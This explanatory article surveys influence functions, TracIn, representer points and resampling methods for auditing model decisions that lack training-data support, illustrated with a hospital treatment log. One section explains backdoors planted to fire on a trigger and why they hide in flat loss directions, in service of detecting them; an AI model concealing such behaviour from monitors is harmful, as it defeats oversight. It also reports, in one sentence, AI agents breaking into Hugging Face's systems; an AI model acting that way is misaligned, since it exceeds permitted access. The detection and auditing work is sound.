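# Detecting Decisions That Training Data Does Not Support: Influence Tracing Compared with Representation and Confidence Scores

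## What it means for a decision to lack support in the training data

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs fit the training examples well. The trained network then computes an output for any input of the right format, even one that doesn't resemble those examples. A classifier that has seen only cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), it may do so confidently if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. Networks that recommend treatments or steer robots can also select an action that nobody took in comparable training cases.

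A decision audit examines a system's individual decisions to establish what they are based on and whether anyone should rely on them. Influence methods estimate how much a decision would have changed if one training case had carried more or less weight in training. Representation methods measure how far an input is from the training cases in the network's representation, the vector of activations it computes just before its final layer. Confidence methods use a number taken from the network's outputs alone, such as the probability it assigns to its chosen action. Comparing these methods first requires defining what it means for a decision to have no support in the training data.

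### Support when the data are finite

Statisticians treat training cases as draws from a probability distribution. The support of that distribution is the set $S = \{x : p(x) > 0\}$ of inputs with positive probability, or positive density if the inputs are continuous. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, call an input out-of-distribution when it falls outside $S$, meaning the process that generated the training data could not have produced it.

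In practice, an auditor does not know $p$. She has only a finite list of $n$ training cases, which is compatible with many distributions whose supports differ widely. If she counts only the recorded inputs as supported, every new patient or photograph lies outside the support. Fitting a bell curve to the same records gives a density that is positive everywhere, so no input lies outside, however strange. Counting the space between the training points as supported does not help much either. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites a result of Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in high-dimensional data such as images, a new sample almost never falls within the convex hull of the training set (the smallest convex region that contains every training point). Even ordinary test images require extrapolation in this sense, since a colour image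 of only 32 by 32 pixels is already a vector of 3,072 numbers.

So in practice, a threshold replaces zero. One option is to say that an input lacks support if its density satisfies $p(x) \le \eta$ for some small $\eta$. This criterion depends on the units. Yoon and colleagues note that an invertible change of coordinates can distort a low-density region arbitrarily, but does not affect the strict definition of support. Suppose the density of a drug dose is 0.01 per milligram at 1 mg and 0.001 at 100 mg, so the larger dose looks ten times rarer. Recording doses on a natural logarithmic scale multiplies each density by the dose. The densities become 0.01 and 0.1, so the smaller dose now looks rarer.

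The alternative is to count similar cases. The auditor fixes a number $k$, finds the distance $r_k$ from the input to its $k$-th nearest training case, and estimates the density as $\hat{p}(x) = k / (c\,n\,r_k^{d})$, where $n$ is the number of training cases, $d$ the number of dimensions and $c$ a constant for the volume of a ball. A large $r_k$ means there is little training data near the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) gives a rate for the expected error of this estimate, with two terms. As $k$ increases, $\sqrt{1/k}$ shrinks because more neighbours average out the noise, but $(k/n)^{1/d}$ grows because the added neighbours are farther from the input. With 50 neighbours among 50,000 cases, the second term is about 0.03 in two dimensions and about 0.95 in 128, so a neighbour count in a high-dimensional space is a poor estimate of density even when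 the data set is large.

Deciding which inputs lack support requires judgement. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) hold that there is no universal mathematical definition of an out-of-distribution input. In their paper, they count both inputs outside the support and inputs that are merely unlikely. An auditor who calls an input unsupported has therefore chosen a measure of similarity and a cutoff.

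### Unfamiliar inputs and untried actions

A hospital might train a network on its log of past treatments, where each record holds a patient's age, diagnosis and test results, the drug given, and whether the patient recovered. Of 20,000 patients in the log, say 4,000 are over 80. None of them received drug B, although many younger patients did. If the network recommends drug B for a woman of 84, a check on the input alone would find nothing unusual, because the log contains thousands of patients like her. But since none of those patients received drug B, the network must have based its estimate of the drug's effect on younger people.

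The probability of a logged pair of patient $x$ and drug $a$ is the product of two factors, $p(x,a) = p(x)\,\pi_0(a \mid x)$. Here $p(x)$ is how common such patients are, and $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ is how often the doctors chose drug $a$ for them. An input lacks support when $p(x)$ is zero or nearly zero, and an action lacks support when $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ is zero or nearly zero.

The patient and the treatment can each be familiar or unfamiliar, which gives four situations. If the network recommends drug A for a woman of 60, both are familiar, and the auditor can look up hundreds of precedents. Recommending drug B for a patient of 84 pairs a familiar input with an unsupported action. If the hospital treats only adults and somebody enters the record of a child of six, the input is unfamiliar. Drug A would still look familiar as an action, but only because it is common among the adults in the log.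 If the network instead recommends a drug for the child that appears nowhere in the log, neither the input nor the action has a precedent.

The child's case is a problem for the definition because $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ equals $p(x,a)/p(x)$, which is zero divided by zero for an input that never occurs. Research on treatment effects avoids this problem by excluding such inputs from its standard requirement, positivity, under which every treatment of interest must have a positive probability. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) states the requirement only for combinations of patient characteristics that can occur. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the set of supported actions as empty for a situation absent from the data, which makes every action unsupported. An auditor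 could also use the nearest recorded patients, but the result would depend on how "nearest" is defined, since the child's neighbours are 18-year-olds when matched by age but might be 70 when matched by diagnosis. It makes sense to check the input first, and to assess the action only if there are comparable cases in which somebody could have taken it.

A zero in the log can also have different causes. Sometimes a rule excludes a group from treatment. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) describes a case close to the hospital example, in which doctors withhold a treatment from a group of patients because of their age or other illnesses. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, notes that under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24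 hours after a stroke are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs. More logging under the same rule would not fill such a gap. In other groups, the treatment was possible but by chance no one received it.

The size of a group helps show whether a treatment is missing from it because of a rule or by chance. If none of 4,000 patients received drug B, the true rate is below about 0.075 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the auditor should suspect a rule. If the log holds only twelve patients aged over 95 and none received the drug, the true rate could still be as high as 22 per cent at the same confidence level. The distinction matters because a rule usually has a reason, perhaps a known danger, that may not appear anywhere in the network's training data.

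In practice, the cutoff for actions is also a small positive number rather than zero. Ni and colleagues count an action as supported if its share of the recorded choices in that situation exceeds a small $\epsilon$. *Regression and Causality* (2020) treats an estimated treatment probability below roughly 0.01 as a warning sign and notes that gaps can stay hidden where whole combinations of patient characteristics are missing. When there are many possible actions, most will fail any such test. *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations* (2024) considers even a non-zero probability unrealistic when the "treatments" are a very large number of health-care providers.

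### Support, error, confidence and ambiguity

A decision lacks support when the evidence behind it is poor, but it can still be correct. Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened photographs and passed them to an image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4 per cent at a brightness factor of 2 and to 37.9 per cent at a factor of 4. It is unclear at which step the pictures leave the training distribution, but the classifier labelled many of the altered ones correctly. It also misclassified some familiar images, including 127 of the 50,000 it was trained on.

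They then tested how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would detect errors. They could simulate one because they knew which test images came from the original data, and they did so for 27 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, each with two network architectures. When the unfamiliar images showed objects from classes the network could not name, every image the detector rejected was necessarily an error. But the detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of all errors, because the rest occurred on familiar images. That percentage would change with the proportion of familiar to unfamiliar images in the test, but the detector would still miss some errors for any network that makes mistakes on familiar data.

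In the hospital, a patient of 60 may die on drug A although hundreds like her recovered, and drug B may be the best choice for a patient of 84 although it is untried at that age. Ni and colleagues emphasize the second possibility because they consider an action outside the data unresolved rather than inherently bad. That is a fair argument for a system that can try actions and correct itself, but it is less reassuring for a patient who receives the untried drug.

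A network can have low confidence in a decision even when the training data supports it well. Suppose the log contains a thousand men of 70 with the same diagnosis, all treated with drug A, and half of them recovered. The network should put the chance of recovery near 0.5, and more records of the same kind would not change that estimate. D'Angelo and Henning call this ambiguity in the data aleatoric uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that confidence methods conflate this uncertainty about which known label fits an input with uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the known distribution.

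Epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce, can be low even where the training data provide no support. D'Angelo and Henning give a small example in which only two functions could have generated the data, and the two differ at every input. Observations from a narrow range are enough to rule one of them out, which leaves no uncertainty anywhere, even at inputs far from every observation. The confidence at those distant inputs is justified if the initial assumption about which functions were possible is right, but it comes from that assumption and not from the training data.

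### Logged data

The hospital's records are logged data, which means they include the outcome of the drug the doctors gave but not what any other drug would have done. The rule the doctors used to choose, $\pi_0$ above, is the behaviour policy. Often nobody has written it down, so the auditor has to estimate it from the doctors' choices.

The label on a photograph, by contrast, determines the outcome of every possible answer. The label "cat" makes "cat" right and "dog" wrong. Even if no desert scene in the training set is labelled "polar bear", the network still learns that "polar bear" was the wrong answer for each of those scenes. But if no patient over 80 received drug B, the data contain no outcomes from which to learn how the drug works in that group. Unsupported actions therefore arise mainly in logged data, which record outcomes only for the actions that were chosen.

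Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call these gaps blind spots and show that more data of the same kind does not remove them. They study a common way to evaluate a new decision rule from old logs, which multiplies each logged reward by the ratio of the new rule's probability for that action to the behaviour policy's. Actions with zero probability under the behaviour policy never enter the log, so the estimate leaves out their rewards. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good rule earns −0.1 on average while a bad rule earns −0.7. If the bad rule takes untried actions 60 per cent of the time, at −1 each, the estimate leaves out that −0.6 and gives −0.1, the same as for the good rule, even with infinitely many records.

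Methods that predict the value of each action also have trouble where the training data lacks support. A network will produce a value for an untried action, and that value may be far too high because no outcome ever corrected it. A rule that picks the action with the highest predicted value then tends to choose overestimated actions, a danger that *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) describes. One remedy is a support constraint, which limits the learned rule to actions that the behaviour policy takes with positive probability in the same situation.

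### What the auditor holds

The checks an auditor can run depend on which materials the auditor can access. Listing those materials is safer than relying on the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box, because papers differ on where training data belongs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes training data in white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) reserve that term for weights and activations, and place data and documentation under "outside-the-box" access.

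| The auditor holds | What this allows |
|---|---|
| Decisions only | Comparing decisions across repeated or altered queries |
| Decisions with their probabilities | Confidence scores |
| Weights and a trusted sample | Confidence scores, and representation distances to the sample |
| Training data only | Counts of comparable inputs, and of the actions taken in them |
| Weights and training data | All of the above, with distances to the actual training cases, and influence scores |

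A trusted sample is a set of cases that the auditor has good reason to believe come from the same distribution as the training data. She can use it in place of the training data to measure distance, but not to trace influence, because the network was not trained on those cases. In the fourth row, an auditor who has only the hospital's log could find the gap at drug B without using the network.

Outside auditors often have much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access to the most advanced systems as dependent on the developer's discretion and often restricted to queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, recount the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days and could not query the main model involved. In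 the paper's experiments, the value of deeper access depended on the task. More queries and a larger auditing model helped more than deeper access in estimating how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups. Access to hidden layers was decisive for detecting that a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Such a substitution could also make confidence scores misleading, because they depend on the outputs the auditor receives.

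### How to score a detector

A detector of unsupported decisions gives each case a score and uses a threshold to decide which cases to flag. Papers differ on what a high score means. Yoon and colleagues assign higher scores to outliers, whereas *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) assigns them to familiar inputs.

The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If higher scores mean less support, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn unsupported case scores above a randomly drawn supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three unsupported cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four supported cases score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsupported case scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold,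 but the result depends heavily on which unsupported cases the tester picked. Yoon and colleagues tested one distance-based detector on a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its AUROC was 0.993 when the unfamiliar images showed house numbers and 0.796 when they showed faces.

An auditor has to choose a threshold, and a second measure sets it so that the detector correctly recognises 95 per cent of one class. Papers differ on which class they use. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of the familiar cases pass as familiar. Its "false positives" are the unfamiliar cases that also pass, which an auditor would call misses. Other papers require the detector to catch 95 per cent of the unsupported cases and report the share of supported cases that it flags. These are false alarms, and where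 unsupported decisions are rare, even a small share of them can outnumber the true alarms. A reported rate of 20 per cent means under the first convention that the detector misses a fifth of the unsupported decisions, and under the second that someone must review a fifth of the supported ones unnecessarily.

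## How influence methods trace a decision to training cases

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) lists basic questions about trained networks that are hard to answer, including whether the training data support a prediction well or the prediction was random. The most direct test would be to delete a training case, retrain the network and see how much the decision changes. Repeating this for each of the 20,000 patients in the hospital's log would take 20,000 training runs. Influence methods estimate the results of those runs from a network trained only once.

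### The influence function

Training searches for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$, where $L(z_i,\theta)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ fits training case $z_i$. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from robust statistics that starts by giving one case $z$ slightly more weight. Adding $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ to the average loss shifts the minimum to new weights $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The gradient, which is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, is zero at a minimum, so

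$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

The gradient of $R$ was also zero at the old minimum. For a small $\epsilon$, its value at the new one is therefore about $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the weights gives $\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. To get from the weights to the decision, the auditor multiplies by the gradient of whichever output $g$ she wants to trace:

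$$\frac{dg}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla g^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each case starts with a weight of $1/n$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ predicts the effect of deleting it.

Suppose 100 patients received drug A and 75 of them recovered. A model with a single parameter $\theta$ estimates the chance of recovery by minimising the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(y-\theta)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a patient who recovered and 0 otherwise. The estimate is 0.75, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient for a recovered patient is $0.75 - 1 = -0.25$. The formula predicts that deleting one such patient would lower the estimate by 0.25/100, or 0.0025. Refitting the model without that patient lowers it by exactly $0.75 - 74/99$, or about 0.00253.

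The derivation assumes that the average loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached its minimum. Neural networks violate both assumptions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that a network's Hessian often has no inverse, or has negative curvature in some directions. The usual substitute is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, an approximation that never has negative curvature, plus a damping term $\lambda I$ that makes it invertible. The Hessian is also very large, with a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product $H^{-1}\nabla g$ once for each decision. Each training case then requires only its own gradient and one inner product.

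Papers also use different signs for influence scores. In Koh and Liang's formula for the loss on a test case, a helpful training case gets a negative score, because more weight on it lowers that loss. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) reverses the sign, as the examples here do, so that helpful cases get positive scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd call training cases with positive influence "proponents" and those with negative influence "opponents".

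An auditor rarely knows the correct answer to the decision she is examining. She can still compute a loss by using the network's own choice as the label, since Hammoudeh and Lowd's definition of influence allows any label for the query. She can then identify the training cases that pushed the network towards that choice, whether or not it was right.

### Following the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates influence without the Hessian. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a few training cases and moves the weights a short way against the gradient of their loss. A step on case $z_i$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$, which changes the loss on a query $z$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla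 L(z_i,\theta)$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step lowers the query's loss.

Adding up the steps that used $z_i$ gives its total contribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the method as a way to split the change in the query's loss, from the randomly initialised network to the trained one, among the individual training cases. Nobody stores the weights after every step of a long run, so in practice the sum covers a set of saved checkpoints $c$:

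$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i,z) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L(z,\theta_c)\cdot\nabla L(z_i,\theta_c).$$

Garima and colleagues reduce computation further by using only some of the network's layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

Outside auditors often receive only the final network. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, show that TracIn then reduces to a single gradient product, which they call Grad-Dot. They argue that an auditor cannot reconstruct from the final network how much a case contributed during training, and can only measure how sensitive the network is to that case now, for instance by training it a little further with and without the case. A patient whose record shaped the network early in training could have a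 small score under this measure.

### What a gradient product contains

For the last layer of a network that chooses among actions, the gradient product has a simple form. Suppose the hospital trains a network to predict which drug its doctors would give. The last layer multiplies the representation $\phi(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get one score per drug, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities $p$ by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The loss on patient $x$ with drug $a$ is $-\log p_a$. Its derivative with respect to the scores is the error vector $p - e_a$, where $e_a$ has a 1 in the position of drug $a$ and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $W$ is the matrix $(p-e_a)\,\phi(x)^\top$. Multiplying this entry by entry with the matching matrix for training case $(x_i,a_i)$ and adding up the results gives

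$$\nabla_W L(x,a)\cdot\nabla_W L(x_i,a_i) = \big[(p-e_a)\cdot(p_i-e_{a_i})\big]\,\big[\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)\big].$$

Final-layer influence is the similarity between the representations of the test and training cases, multiplied by the agreement between their error terms. Koh and Liang derive a similar formula for logistic regression, a two-class model without hidden layers. Their formula also has one error term for each case, but it has the inverse Hessian between the two inputs.

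Because of the error terms, influence depends on the action, unlike a distance between inputs. Suppose the network recommends drug B to an 84-year-old patient with probability 0.7, perhaps because her diagnosis resembles that of younger patients who received it. With the drugs in the order A, B, her error vector is $(0.3, -0.3)$. An 82-year-old who received drug A, to which the network gave a probability of 0.8, has the error vector $(-0.2, 0.2)$. The dot product of the two error vectors is $-0.12$, so if the two patients' representations are similar, the 82-year-old's record counts against drug B. A younger patient who received drug B, also at probability 0.8, contributes $+0.12$ times a smaller similarity. The trace would therefore list patients her own age as opponents and younger ones as proponents, and an auditor should expect this pattern where the log has a gap.

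Including the inverse Hessian can change this pattern. In Koh and Liang's experiment with handwritten digits, a plain inner product made every training image with the test image's label look helpful, because pixel values are never negative. The full influence function showed that many of those images were harmful.

If the hospital's network instead has a separate output for the chance of recovery with each drug, a record of drug A trains only the output for drug A. The last-layer gradients for the two drugs are then in different rows of $W$, so their dot product is zero. Records of drug A can still affect the prediction for drug B through the earlier layers, which both outputs share.

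The last layer also allows a decomposition into representer points, which Hammoudeh and Lowd count among the seven most influential methods. Suppose training adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the average loss and reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Then $\lambda W$ must balance the average of the training gradients, so $W = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_i (e_{a_i}-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top$. Multiplying by $\phi(x)$ gives the network's scores for a new patient:

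$$W\phi(x) = \sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda n}\,(e_{a_i}-p_i)\,\big[\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x)\big].$$

Every score is a sum with one term per training case, so the auditor can see which records raised the score for drug B and by how much. The decomposition is exact only if the last layer has converged under the penalty. If it has not, she can retrain that layer until it converges, but then she is auditing a slightly different network.

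### The size of an influence as a support score

An auditor could call a decision supported if at least one training case has a large influence on it, or if all the influences add up to a large total, but neither rule works well without correction.

A large individual influence-function score can mean that data are scarce. Suppose a model estimates a separate recovery rate for each age group. If twelve patients over 95 received drug A and nine recovered, deleting one of the nine lowers the group's estimate by about 2 percentage points. In a group of 4,000 with the same recovery rate, deleting one recovered patient lowers it by about 0.006 points. The inverse Hessian accounts for the difference, because it measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training cases to removing one. A plain gradient product omits this resistance, so its largest value indicates how closely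 the best precedent matches but not how many other precedents there are.

Adding up the signed scores is no better. At an exact minimum of the average loss, the training gradients sum to zero, so the influence-function scores also sum to zero for every decision. TracIn's total is not zero, but it largely reflects the network's confidence, because it approximates how much the query's loss falls over the whole training run. With two drugs and an initial probability of 0.5, the loss on the chosen drug starts at 0.69. If the final probability is 0.99, the loss ends at 0.01 and the total is about 0.68. If the final probability is 0.6, the loss ends at 0.51 and the total is about 0.18. These totals are the same whether or not the log contains comparable patients.

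She could add only the positive scores, or ignore the signs, but the error terms would still distort the result. With two drugs and a probability of 0.99 for the chosen one, the query's error vector is $(-0.01, 0.01)$, with length 0.014. At a probability of 0.6, it is $(-0.4, 0.4)$, with length 0.57. Every final-layer gradient product is therefore 40 times smaller for the confident decision, regardless of how well the training data supports it. TracIn reduces this effect if it includes early checkpoints, when the network was not yet confident.

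The distortion can reverse a ranking. Suppose the patient in a training case received the same drug, and the network gave that drug a probability of 0.9. If the case's representation has a perfect similarity of 1 to the confident query's, the influence is 0.002. A less confident query with a similarity of only 0.1 gets 0.008, four times as much, even though the training case is a much weaker precedent for that decision.

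Training cases that the network fits badly also distort traces, because their errors are larger. When the network gives the recorded drug a probability of 0.1, the error is nine times as large as when it gives 0.9. Badly fitted cases, which are often mislabelled or unusual, therefore dominate the traces of many different decisions. Barshan and colleagues measured this dominance in a network trained on small photographs. They took the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images and found only 4,869 different images in total. On average, the network gave the correct labels of these images a probability of just 0.511.

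### Correcting for confidence

Barshan and colleagues' remedy, RelatIF, divides each influence by the training case's overall effect on the model. It measures that effect either by the length of the weight change that the case causes, $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)\rVert$, or by the square root of the case's influence on itself. In the same experiment, this raised the number of different training images to 26,430 and their average probability to 0.928. But RelatIF does not adjust for the length of the query's gradient. That length is the same for every training case, so it does not affect their order within a single trace, but it does matter to an auditor who wants to compare one decision with another.

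Cosine normalisation divides the dot product of two gradients by their lengths, and Wei and colleagues call the result Grad-Cos. The final-layer identity reduces this score to the cosine between the error vectors times the cosine between the representations. With only two actions, the error vectors always point in the same or opposite directions, so the first cosine is $+1$ if the training case has the query's action and $-1$ if it does not. The influence score is then a representation score whose sign separates precedents from counterexamples. With more actions, the error vectors can also differ in how they spread the remaining probability. Normalisation becomes unreliable when the model is extremely confident, because the gradient is then nearly zero and rounding errors can determine its direction.

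Alternatively, the auditor can trace the margin instead of the loss, since Wei and colleagues' framework permits any function of the network's output. The margin is the score of the chosen action $a$ minus that of its closest competing action $b$, taken before the softmax. Its gradient in the last layer is $(e_a - e_b)\,\phi(x)^\top$, which does not contain $p$. Since the margin is a difference of two scores, this trace ranks training cases exactly as the representer decomposition does. It keeps the training case's error term, so badly fitted records still dominate unless the auditor also applies RelatIF's division.

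The table shows this calculation for two actions and a training case with the same action as the query. Both representations have length 1, their similarity is 0.9, and the identity matrix replaces the Hessian.

| Score | Query at 0.99, case at 0.9 | Query at 0.6, case at 0.9 | Query at 0.99, case at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 0.0018 | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| RelatIF | 0.013 | 0.51 | 0.013 |
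| Cosine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Margin | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| Margin with RelatIF's division | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

Only the cosine and the divided margin give the same score in all three columns, as a measure of support should when the similarity is the same. They do so by discarding the sizes of both error terms, which made up most of the difference between influence and representation similarity in the last layer. In this two-action case, influence still adds the comparison of actions and any information from earlier layers or the Hessian.

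### Correlation with trusted cases

Another way to measure influence is to disturb the trained weights slightly and see which losses change together. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, draw many sets of weights near $\hat\theta$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i L(z_i,\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big).$$

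The sampler takes gradient steps on the training loss with added random noise, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards their trained values. If we multiply the loss of case $z_i$ in the training loss by a weight $\beta_i$ and differentiate the expected output with respect to $\beta_i$, we get $-\mathrm{Cov}(L(z_i,\theta), g(\theta))$, so the effect of upweighting a case is the negative covariance between its loss and the output. If $g$ is the query's loss and the two losses rise and fall together, more weight on the case would lower the query's loss.

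Computing this covariance does not require a Hessian. To first order, it equals the damped influence function $\nabla g^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$, where $H$ now sums over the training cases instead of averaging. The sampling method also captures higher-order effects and works for any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC, a widely used approximation to the inverse Hessian, covers only linear and convolutional layers. However, Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler may explore a network's weights in a biased way, and that they have no rigorous rule for choosing settings such as $\gamma$, which help define the quantity being estimated.

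They also divide the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses to get a correlation between $-1$ and 1, because cases with highly variable losses can otherwise dominate. To first order, this is cosine normalisation with directions weighted by $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, so it removes the effect of the query's confidence in the same way.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use this correlation to detect outputs that a network produces through an unusual internal process, even when the outputs look normal. They replace the training data with a trusted set of cases on which the network is known to behave normally, and compute the query's loss with the network's own prediction as the label. If the query's loss correlates with those of trusted cases, the network probably relies on the same internal features for both. If it correlates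 with none of them, the detector flags the output because the trusted cases cannot explain it.

The score is either the average correlation with all trusted cases or the highest average within any one class. The second version requires a match with only one class, because a normal photograph of a cat need not resemble trusted photographs of trucks. Keenan and colleagues expect the network to spread its probabilities more widely on unfamiliar inputs, so for these they track how far the whole output distribution moves when the weights change, instead of tracking the loss on one predicted class.

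Two cases can be correlated just because they receive the same prediction. The last layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's score, and changing that constant affects every case with that prediction. In the final-layer identity, a bias adds 1 to $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)$, so even two unrelated representations produce a non-zero influence. For this reason, a version of the detector that processes many queries together ignores direct similarities between cases with the same predicted class. The simpler scores, which are computed for each query as it arrives, do not exclude these similarities.

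The sampling takes a lot of computation because the network must process every case again for each set of weights. On one H100 graphics processor, Keenan and colleagues needed about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 sets of weights. For a language model with two billion parameters, sampling 1,000 sets took 12 seconds per text, while detectors based on representations took roughly 0.1 seconds. They suggest running a faster representation monitor first and using sampling to check only the cases it flags.

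### Why anomalous decisions might correlate weakly

Keenan and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the shape of the loss on the trusted cases. This loss rises quickly when the weights move in a sharp direction and barely changes when they move in a flat one. Their main test case is a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training so that a trigger in the input produces an output the attacker chose. A backdoor that used sharp directions would disturb the network's normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it, so a backdoor that stays hidden must rely mainly on flat directions.

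The covariance is a sum over directions. Each term multiplies the two gradients' components along one direction and weights the product by $1/(\beta\lambda_j+\gamma)$, where $\lambda_j$ is the direction's curvature and $\beta$ sets how strongly the trusted loss constrains the sampler. If the trusted cases' gradients lie entirely in sharp directions and the backdoor's lie entirely in flat ones, every term is zero, and so is the correlation.

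Keenan and colleagues concede that real gradients do not separate completely into sharp and flat parts. They define a gradient's energy in each direction as that direction's share of its squared length, and some energy leaks between the two parts. Even a small leak can matter a great deal because the covariance gives flat directions more weight. Suppose there is one sharp direction with curvature 100 and one flat direction with curvature 0, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1. Their weights are then 1/101 and 1. If 2 per cent of each gradient's energy leaks into the other direction, with matching signs, the correlation between a trusted case and the backdoor rises from 0 to 0.83. Two trusted cases with the same energies and signs would still correlate perfectly, so a much smaller gap remains. In a network with thousands of flat directions, the leaked parts would partly cancel if their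 signs differ.

In general, detection requires trusted cases to correlate more strongly with clean inputs than with anomalous ones. Keenan and colleagues assume that all gradients align positively and express this condition as the squared ratio of the two correlations, which must exceed 1. They measured 1.15 in a digit-classifying network of about 12,500 weights, so clean inputs would correlate only about 7 per cent more strongly. The measured alignments were lower for backdoored inputs than for clean ones, which should widen the gap. In the same network, 90 per cent of the gradients' energy lay in 208 directions for clean inputs and 1,605 for backdoored ones. These measurements support the argument for one small network, but Keenan and colleagues did not test larger ones. They also note that their derivation assumes an invertible Hessian, which real networks lack.

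The argument applies less directly to decisions that merely lack support. An attacker has a reason to keep a backdoor away from the features the network normally uses, but nothing similar shapes the network's response to an unfamiliar patient. If her record activates features that almost no training case used, the loss is flat in the corresponding weights and the correlation should be low. But if the network treats her as an ordinary younger patient, her gradient lies in the same sharp directions as the gradients of younger patients. The recommendation of drug B for her at age 84 could then correlate strongly with trusted cases of 50-year-olds who received drug B, although no patient her age received it.

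### The spread under resampled training data

A third kind of support score estimates how much a prediction would vary if the hospital had collected a different sample of patients. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, imitates this by drawing $n$ cases at random from the log, with some appearing several times and others not at all, and training a new model on each draw. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, replace the retraining with influence functions in an algorithm they call resampling uncertainty estimation. If case $i$ appears $w_i$ times in a draw, the new weights are approximately

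$$\theta^* = \hat\theta - \tilde H^{-1}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

where $\tilde H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss plus damping. The auditor repeats this for many draws and takes the standard deviation of the resulting predictions as the uncertainty score.

For large data sets, Schulam and Saria show that the variance for a prediction $f(x)$ is approximately

$$\sum_i r_i^2\,\big[\nabla f(x)^\top \tilde H^{-1}\nabla f(x_i)\big]^2.$$

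Here $r_i$ is the model's error on training case $i$, and the squared bracket measures how similarly the model treats that case and the query. They argue that the score reflects both whether there are similar training cases and whether the model fits those cases well. In the example with a 75 per cent recovery rate, the spread is 12.5 percentage points for a group of 12 patients, 4.3 points for 100 and 0.7 points for 4,000.

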